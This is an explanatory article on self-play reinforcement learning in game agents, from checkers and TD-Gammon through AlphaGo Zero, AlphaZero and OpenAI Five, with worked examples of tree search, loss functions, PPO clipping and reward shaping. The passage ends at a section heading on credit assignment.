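# Self-play training: AlphaGo Zero, Dota 2, StarCraft II and the limits of superhuman game agents

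## What is self-play, and why would it make an agent stronger?

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction between an agent and copies or past versions of itself. The agent's opponent therefore improves as the agent does. Three programs made the method famous. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games. OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, beat the world champions at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, began with human games of StarCraft II and reached Grandmaster, the top league of its online ladder, but nobody has shown that it could beat the best professionals.

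### The basic terms, in a game with ten counters

Put ten counters on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two of them, and whoever removes the last counter wins.

A program can learn this game by reinforcement learning, which means learning from a numerical reward instead of from examples of correct moves. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a reward and changes its behaviour to collect more. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end of the game, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier moves earned it. The game is zero-sum because the two players' rewards always add up to zero.

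The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Before training, the policy might amount to a coin toss, with one counter and two counters equally likely at every turn. A value function estimates the expected result from a given situation. If both players toss coins, the player to move always wins with one counter left, wins half the time with two left, and wins a quarter of the time with three. (From three, taking one leaves the opponent an even chance, and taking two leaves a single counter for the opponent to pick up. The average of ½ and 0 is ¼.)

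These win rates from random play are enough to produce a perfect policy for games of up to ten counters. The agent chooses the move that leaves its opponent with the lowest win rate. With four counters left, taking two leaves the opponent a position worth 50%, while taking one leaves a position worth 25%, so the agent should take one. That is the winning move, because a player facing three counters loses to correct play whatever they do. The same method finds the winning move from every position that has one, which is always to leave a multiple of three.

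In Go, the values that random play produces are a poor guide to good play. The improved policy therefore has to play new games, which give better values, which improve the policy again. Large games also have far too many positions for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the probabilities and values instead, but the loop is the same.

To measure progress, researchers use the Elo rating, a strength scale from chess on which only differences matter. A player who leads by D points should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. A 200-point lead therefore means winning about 75% of games, and a 400-point lead about 91%. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives the same 75% figure for its AlphaGo Zero ratings. A rating also depends on the pool of opponents, which matters when the pool consists largely of agents related to the one being rated.

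### Unlimited games against an equal

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). The supply of human games is limited, and Silver and colleagues point out that learning from them may also limit how strong a program can become. Self-play at least removes the shortage of games. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in about three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Because the agent plays both sides, it can learn from both the winner's and the loser's moves.

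The number of games alone would not explain the improvement, because a program could also play millions of games against a fixed opponent. If the opponent in the counter game always takes one, an agent can learn to leave two counters, wait for the opponent to take one, and collect the last. This wins every time against that opponent but loses to anyone who takes both. If the agent plays a copy of itself instead, the habit lasts only until the copy tries taking two.

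More generally, an evenly matched opponent is useful because the result of each game carries more information. A game between equals carries one bit, while a game that the agent wins 99% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Some training schemes therefore favor close matches when choosing opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which describes an agent for a card game with chance and hidden cards, weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's average score over their last 50 games. The weight peaks at 0.25 when x is one half and has a floor of 0.01, so an evenly matched opponent gets 25 times the weight of one the learner always beats or always loses to. Plain self-play provides close matches automatically. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a "perfect curriculum" because the agent meets opposition of comparable strength however weak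 or strong it is. The early games are easy because the opponent is a beginner too, and they get harder as the agent improves, without anyone having to design a sequence of lessons.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tested this in a small experiment with a four-player card game in which each player tries to shed their hand first. One agent trained against its current self, one against earlier saved versions of itself, and one only against a fixed rule-based program called Smart. Each trained for 320,000 games, then played 1,000 games against three copies of Smart, where an average player would win 25%. The agent trained only against Smart did worst, winning 37.8% of its games, compared with 40.6% for the agent trained against its earlier versions and 43.5% for the one trained against its current self. This is surprising because, with enough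 practice, an agent trained only against Smart should find the best response to it, meaning the strategy that does best against that particular opponent.

Patwa attributes the result to Smart always playing the same way in the same situation, which kept steering games into the same narrow set of positions. That is plausible, but the amount of training data could also explain the result. In current self-play the agent played all four seats and learned from each, whereas against Smart it played only one, so self-play gave it far more decisions to learn from in the same number of games. Each figure also comes from a single training run, although current self-play came first again, by a smaller margin, when Patwa repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm (32.5% against 29.9% for the specialist).

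Playing against an equal opponent does not guarantee that an agent will improve. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), an agent in self-play can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat its earlier versions as it learns to beat the latest one. This problem strongly influenced how AlphaStar was trained.

### Checkers and backgammon

Self-play is much older than neural networks that can play Go. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a value function, a weighted sum of board features such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 candidate features, and the program learned which 16 to use and how to weight them by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while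 Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

Alpha lost four of its first seven games and played extremely poorly. Some fairly good amateurs who played against it between games 15 and 21 found it tricky but beatable, and by game 28 it was described as "a better-than-average player". Its openings stayed weak, and it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel called the learning erratic. He also fixed the importance of being ahead in pieces by hand, because that term defined the program's goal, so the program was not learning from the rules alone.

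Backgammon gave self-play its first result near the top of human play. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a neural network that looked at a backgammon position and estimated the chances of each outcome. The network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the one with the best estimate for the player whose turn it was. Its weights, w, changed after each move according to the rule

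w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

where Y(t) is the estimate at move t, α is a small step size, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate made at move k. In words, if the position looks better after a move than it did before, the earlier estimate was too low, and the rule raises it. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction reaches back to still earlier estimates. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. This solves the problem of the late reward piece by piece, since every estimate learns from the one after it.

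The network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it was hitting exposed enemy pieces and protecting its own. After 200,000 games, the best network given only the raw board had reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features.

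Tesauro also gave the versions that challenged world-class players Neurogammon's features, and later a short look-ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40. Because backgammon involves dice, 40 games are too few to separate near-equals, so we can conclude only that the program was about as good as the best players. TD-Gammon also influenced human play. For some opening rolls, experts had agreed for 30 years on a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it in tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared.

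### What the method needs

Backgammon suited self-play unusually well because it met several requirements. The first is a fast, accurate simulator. A computer can simulate as many board games as the researcher likes, whereas in finance, Tesauro observed, there may be only a fixed amount of historical data. If the simulator is wrong, the agent will learn its errors too.

The second requirement is a result that a computer can score. Even Go requires some care, because human players stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore used rules that let a computer score any final board, and they stopped any game that reached 722 moves. Scoring is even harder outside games. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules and goal are definite, and he remarked that many economically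 important problems lack definite rules.

An agent in self-play also needs to explore. Suppose two copies of the counters agent always take one. In their games, leaving two counters always wins, and they won't discover otherwise unless one of them tries taking two. Dice protected TD-Gammon from this problem by forcing it into positions it would not have chosen. Tesauro warned that in games without chance an agent might settle on some "horrible strategy" that works only against itself, and cited cases from checkers and Go. The remedy is to add randomness to training. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose its moves at random, with higher probabilities for those its look-ahead search favoured. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI's team varied the characters and equipment in training games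 because human opponents would create situations that less varied training had never included.

### Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. Both players see the whole board and there is no chance, so Go is a game of perfect information. Berner and colleagues estimate that a typical game lasts 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices per move, compared with 80 and 35 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences, too many for a program to check. But the rules are short and each move has an exact effect, so a program can look ahead by trying moves on a simulated board.

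Dota 2 is a real-time game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and the first team to destroy a particular building in the enemy base wins. Players also gather gold and spend it on equipment. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, as many decisions as in 130 games of Go. At each step it had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings and has to guess at the rest. A poor choice in the second minute may lose the game in the fortieth, but thousands of choices made in between may also have contributed to the loss.

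AlphaStar played StarCraft II one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings, runs an economy, and commands up to hundreds of units at once. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions, and about 10^26 possible actions at each step. That last number is not quite comparable with the one for Dota 2, because it counts every combination of an order, the units that should carry it out, a target and the time of the next action, whereas OpenAI's engineers had reduced the options to a limited list. Still, no agent could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Players also can't see the opponent's army and buildings unless one of their units is close enough, so they have to send units to scout.

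## How did AlphaGo Zero learn Go from the rules alone?

AlphaGo Zero looked ahead on a simulated board before every move, in training as well as in matches. This usually found a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. The network then learned to pick the better move without looking ahead, which gave the next look-ahead a better starting point.

### The earlier versions of AlphaGo

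*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described DeepMind's first, more complicated design, AlphaGo, which learned in stages. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and it was right 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. A separate value network learned to predict the winner.

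During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. It also ran many rollouts, which are quick games played to the end from the positions it was considering. A crude but fast policy chose the moves for both sides, and the results showed who tended to win. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the whole system as built from "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students in a reinforcement learning class.

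AlphaGo Fan, the version in that paper, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which had larger networks, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and according to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), it also defeated Ke Jie, then the world number one. Master already used the same type of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the rollouts and some hand-designed descriptions of the board, all of which AlphaGo Zero dropped.

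### What the network computes

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which Silver and colleagues write as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The position includes the last eight boards, because Go forbids some repetitions, and the colour of the player to move, because White receives extra points for going second.

The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. It is the network's policy before any look-ahead. The output v is a value function, a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). A value of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

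### How the search decides where to look

Chess programs traditionally examined every move to some depth to avoid missing a hidden attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, skips most moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that this seemed strange to researchers used to the older approach, but that it worked much better in Go. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, such as rollouts. AlphaGo Zero kept the name and the tree but replaced the sampling with the network's value estimate, v.

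The search builds a tree through repeated simulations. The root of the tree is the current position, and the branches are moves. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. Its p supplies starting probabilities for the moves available there, and the search uses its v to update the record of every move on the path. The sign of v flips from one level to the next because what is good for one player is bad for the other. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

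At every position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

Q + c_puct · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average of all the evaluations that simulations have brought back through this move.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move.
- N is the move's visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through it.
- The total visits are the sum of N over all moves from the same position.
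- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose there are only two moves and c_puct is 1. Move A has P = 0.8, N = 15 and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.2, N = 1 and Q = 0.20. The square root of the 16 total visits is 4, so A scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.30 and B scores 0.20 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.60. The search tries B, even though the network gave A four times the prior probability, because B's single visit is very little evidence and returned a higher value than A's average.

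If the new evaluation of B is −0.6, B's average drops to (0.20 − 0.60)/2 = −0.20. Its score is then about 0.07, against 0.31 for A, so the next simulation goes back to A. If the new evaluation is +0.6, B's average rises to 0.40. If every later evaluation of B is 0.40, B gets every simulation until it has 32 visits to A's 15, and the next simulation then goes to A.

A search can correct the network by looking ahead. A move may look good until the simulations find a strong reply a move or two later, and an unpromising move may lead somewhere better than expected. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the same explanation and warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first preference produce many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

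### How visits become a training target

When the search stops, AlphaGo Zero turns the visit counts into probabilities, π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ), summed over all moves b

The temperature τ controls how strongly π favors the most visited move. In the example where B did worse than expected, one more simulation through A leaves 16 visits for A and 2 for B. With τ = 1, π is 89% for A and 11% for B. With τ = 0.5, the counts are squared first, and A gets 98%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 100%. In each training game, the program sampled its opening moves from π with τ = 1, and afterwards it played the most visited move.

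The network had given A 80% and B 20%, so it should learn to favour A slightly more. In the case where B did well, the counts of 15 and 32 would give B 68%, and the network would have to learn to favour B instead of A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the principle as the network learning to imitate the improved decisions that planning produces.

Visit counts are a more reliable training target than Q, the search's direct estimate of how good each move is. A high Q can rest on a single lucky evaluation, as B's did at first, but a move gets a high visit count only if it keeps its score as the search goes on testing it. The counts also keep some probability on second-best moves, which matters for the next search. In the original AlphaGo, the network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger one that had practised against itself.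 Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on one.

The program runs a new search before every move until both players pass, one resigns or the game reaches its maximum length. The rules then determine the winner. For each position s in the game, the program stores s, the search probabilities π, and z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes, π is available as soon as each search ends, while z is known only when the game ends.

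Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If v was 0.10, the term is (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21 if the player lost and 0.81 if the player won. The expression π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. With its minus sign, this term is smallest when p equals π. For the 89–11 target, it is about 0.377 while the network's probabilities are still 80–20, and would fall to 0.349 if they matched the target exactly. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant c (0.0001). It discourages extreme weights, which can make the network fit the training games too closely.

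A network can memorise games instead of learning to judge positions, because all the positions in a game share the same result and successive positions differ by a single stone. This happened when DeepMind trained the original value network on complete human games: its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions at random from its latest 500,000 games, and a single network learned to predict both moves and results. Silver and colleagues believe this pushed the network towards features useful for both.

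Training started from random weights, so p and v were meaningless at first. The only reliable information was who had won each game, which was determined by the rules. As in the counters game, that was enough to start the loop.

### Noise and the 55% test

The loop can still get stuck. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search will hardly visit it, the visit counts will confirm the network's low opinion, and training will reinforce it. AlphaGo Zero therefore changed the probabilities at the root of every training search:

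P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

where η is a random set of probabilities that add up to one. DeepMind drew η from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the probability on a small share of the moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise happens to give it 0.4. Its P becomes about 0.10, enough for the search to try it. If the move is bad, its evaluations pull Q down and the search abandons it, so the noise costs little.

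This noise applies only to the next move, and every game started from the empty board, so some kinds of position may still be rare. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that the Go program KataGo addresses this by starting some training games from positions reached by a few random moves, or from slightly altered versions of positions in earlier games.

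A new network can also be worse than the old one, and its bad games would then become training data. After every 1,000 updates, AlphaGo Zero saved the network and had it play 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaced the best one in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would win 200 games on average, give or take about 10, so it would pass only around one time in fifty. A true win rate of 55% is worth about 35 Elo points, so the program improved in small steps. Each new best player generated games in batches of 25,000.

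### The knowledge that remained

AlphaGo Zero had no human games or advice about strategy, but according to Silver and colleagues it did have the exact rules of Go, including which moves were legal and how each one changed the board. It also had a procedure for scoring any final position. They also list the network's structure, which was borrowed from image recognition and matched the grid of the board.

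AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so each position gave eight training examples. During the search, it evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation, which helps errors tied to one orientation average out.

All previous Go programs had used a rule that stopped them from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn not to fill them in. The engineers tuned its search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. "From the rules alone" fairly describes the Go knowledge the program was given, but a good deal of engineering experience went into the network and the search.

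### Three days and forty days

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. In the shorter run, which took three days and 4.9 million games, the program became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

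Improvement was smooth. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect from self-play.

The longer run lasted about 40 days, used a network with twice as many of its basic building blocks, and produced 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware | Elo rating |
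|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, close to the 87% win rate that the gap in their ratings predicts.

The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without the search, playing the move with the highest p. It reached a rating of 3,055. At that rating, a network that never looked ahead would be expected to score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which used a search running on 176 graphics processors to beat a professional. The 40 days of training had evidently taught the network a lot of what it would otherwise have needed look-ahead to find. But adding the search raised the rating by 2,130 points, so the network was still far from making it unnecessary.

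The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was better than any human is indirect but strong. Its published matches were all against programs, including two that had beaten the best players in the world, and it beat both. When calculating the ratings, DeepMind also included earlier versions' results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between related programs come out unrealistically high. Match results are less informative about how a program handles unusual opponents. KataGo, which is also superhuman by this standard, has weaknesses that much weaker players can exploit.

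### Did human games hold the earlier versions back?

To find out what self-play contributed, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from the same online server, and gave it the same search. This player was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. It picked the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day run and 51.3% for the one from the 40-day run. Predicting expert moves is evidently a different skill from winning games, and Silver and colleagues take the result as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may play in a qualitatively different way from humans. It preferred some corner sequences that professionals had not known, and it was late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners meet early.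 They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table shows it had the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

The comparison shows that self-play beat imitation of the mostly amateur games on that server, but not whether human games are a harmful starting point for self-play. The closest test is Master, which began with human games, then trained by self-play, and lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. But Master also had rollouts and hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

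Better network design also explains much of the progress since AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so differences in their strength came from architecture rather than from whether people or programs had played the training games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one gained about another 600.

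### AlphaZero: chess and shogi

The algorithm uses little that is specific to Go. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) introduced AlphaZero, a version that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

AlphaZero had to drop some of AlphaGo Zero's assumptions to play chess and shogi as well as Go. Chess games can end in draws, so z could now be 0, and v became the expected result instead of a measure of the chance of winning. Pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero stopped using rotations and reflections, even for Go. It also dropped the 55% test and always generated games with the latest network. Training still worked, so the test was not essential. Most settings were the same for all three games, but the noise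 at the root varied with the typical number of legal moves.

DeepMind used the same learning procedure for each game but trained a separate network from random weights each time. The trained chess network could not play Go, because even its inputs and outputs have the wrong shape. Its output covers 4,672 encoded chess moves, while the Go network's covers 362 moves.

AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In the preliminary chess match, at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the full evaluation a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

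| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% |

The short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs playing games in parallel. Counting only wins also overstates AlphaZero's lead in chess. With draws worth half a point, it scored 57.5%, a lead of only about 52 Elo points, though frequent draws between strong chess players compress the scale. AlphaZero also had more hardware, with four TPUs in addition to ordinary processor cores, while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary cores alone. AlphaZero won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. In Go, it never faced the stronger AlphaGo Zero from the 40-day run.

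AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network directed the search towards the most promising moves. The way the search combined evaluations may also have helped. Chess programs traditionally judge a move by the single evaluation at the end of the line that follows if both sides play their best moves. A neural network's evaluation is sometimes badly wrong, and a search for the best evaluation tends to select those errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors then tend to cancel out.

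Even so, AlphaZero's method does not produce perfect play. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in Go, so Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained their own version on Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can check every move. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. As in the counters game, a perfect player leaves the opponent a losing position whenever one is available. The program played both games well, but it did not consistently leave such positions in Chomp, and it strayed from the best line in Connect Four. When Kong and colleagues added correct moves to the training data, the program made no mistakes in full games of Chomp on a 10 × 11 board, but it still made some on a 9 × 10 board and in Connect Four.

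## How did OpenAI Five learn to beat the Dota 2 world champions?

OpenAI Five learned from the results of its own actions. It played a stretch of a game, compared the results with its value function's predictions, and made the actions that did better than predicted more likely. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network to imitate the results of a tree search, OpenAI Five did not search ahead. Searching would have been much harder in Dota 2. According to OpenAI (2018), the game's code takes milliseconds to advance by one frame, whereas Go and chess programs need nanoseconds, and a search would also have required guessing what the other team was doing out of sight.

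### One network, five heroes

At each time step the network received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, such as each unit's position and health. It condensed them into a single list and passed it to an LSTM (long short-term memory). This kind of neural network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and learns how much of it to keep and how much to overwrite with new information. This memory is useful in Dota 2 because an enemy hero who walks out of sight still matters. The LSTM had 4,096 units and held 84% of the network's 159 million weights.

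The LSTM had separate outputs for the value function and the policy. The policy chose a type of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. Depending on the type, it also chose a target among up to 189 units or a point on a 9 × 9 grid. Hand-written scripts handled a few jobs, including which items to buy.

Five copies of the network with the same weights each controlled one hero. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input identifying its hero. Their other inputs were nearly identical because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. The copies couldn't send each other messages about their plans, so their teamwork had to come from following the same policy with almost the same information.

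### Proximal Policy Optimization

OpenAI's team trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced for tasks such as simulated robot walking and Atari games. PPO starts from an estimate of each action's advantage, A, which is how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. The estimate is built from one-step surprises:

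δ = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

V is the value function, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. If V was 1.0 before an action, the action brought a reward of 0.3, and V was 1.1 afterwards, the surprise is about +0.4. The advantage adds up this surprise and the ones that follow, weighting each γλ times as much as the one before. λ is similar to the λ in TD-Gammon. OpenAI Five set it to 0.95, so a surprise 20 steps later, or about 2.7 seconds, counted roughly a third as much as an immediate one.

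The simplest way to use the advantages would be to raise the probability of every action with a positive A and lower the rest. But the advantages come from a limited sample of games played by the old policy. If an update changes the policy a lot, they may no longer be accurate, and the new policy can be much worse. PPO therefore limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one action. It maximises the average of

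min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy cast a certain spell 10% of the time and the spell had an advantage of +2. Raising its probability to 12% raises the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it further gains nothing, because the objective is clipped once r exceeds 1.2. If the advantage were −2 instead, lowering the probability to 8% would raise the objective from −2 to −1.6, and lowering it further would gain nothing.

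The minimum matters when the policy moves in the wrong direction. The same weights determine the probabilities of all actions, so an update meant to improve another decision might raise the bad spell's probability to 15%. Clipping alone would hold the objective at −2.4, leaving no gradient to correct the mistake. The minimum selects the unclipped −3 instead, so training still pushes the probability back down.

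Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result on each task 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no limit on the updates, it was −0.39, because on one task the policy became much worse than random. Researchers later used PPO to train language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the clipping there.

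### Choosing opponents from the past

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions. Playing older versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", Berner and colleagues' term for the forgetting that self-play can cause.

The older opponents did not all appear equally often. Each past version i had a quality score q_i, and the program chose it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the current agent beat it, the score fell:

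q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i)

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i compensates for the fact that the agent meets some opponents more often than others, so on average a score falls in proportion to how reliably the agent beats that opponent. Versions that could still win therefore stayed in use longest. When the agent was improving quickly, older versions soon dropped out, but later in training, when progress was slower, it played against a much wider range of them.

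### Rewards before the end of the game

AlphaGo Zero learned only from wins and losses. OpenAI's team added rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad, a technique called reward shaping. Berner and colleagues list the weights, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
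| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | The hero affected |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience. The −0.6 penalty for the kill cancels the reward for the first 100 gold.

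A hero earned 6 points for every 1,000 gold, more than the reward for winning. In self-play, both teams might therefore learn to collect gold in peace and let the game go on. To prevent this, the training program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If all ten heroes collect 1,000 gold, each receives 6 − 6 = 0, so a hero can gain only by doing better than the enemy team's average. OpenAI explained that this stops the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". It also restores the game's zero-sum structure, because the ten heroes' rewards always add up to zero.

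Heroes become much stronger during a game, so they earn far more gold and destroy far more late in the game than early on. To keep the agent from neglecting the early game, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 points instead of 6, while winning was still worth 5.

The team also had to decide how much heroes should share. A setting called team spirit, τ, mixed each hero's own reward with the team average:

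final reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

If one hero earns 1 point and the others nothing, τ = 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five get 0.2. Full sharing matches the real goal, but early in training it makes it harder to learn which hero's actions were useful. In small experiments, heroes that shared no reward learned fastest at the very start, but those that shared part of it soon overtook them. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five.

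Berner and colleagues also trained an agent only on wins and losses, without the extra rewards. It learned much more slowly, but it still reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo. On their version of the scale, random play is 0, a hand-written program that could beat beginners is about 105, and the agent that beat the world champions is 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The extra rewards evidently greatly reduced the training needed, but the experiment was too small to tell whether wins and losses alone could have produced a champion.

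Shaped rewards can also hide improvements. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's weights to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The team believes training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

### Credit over several minutes

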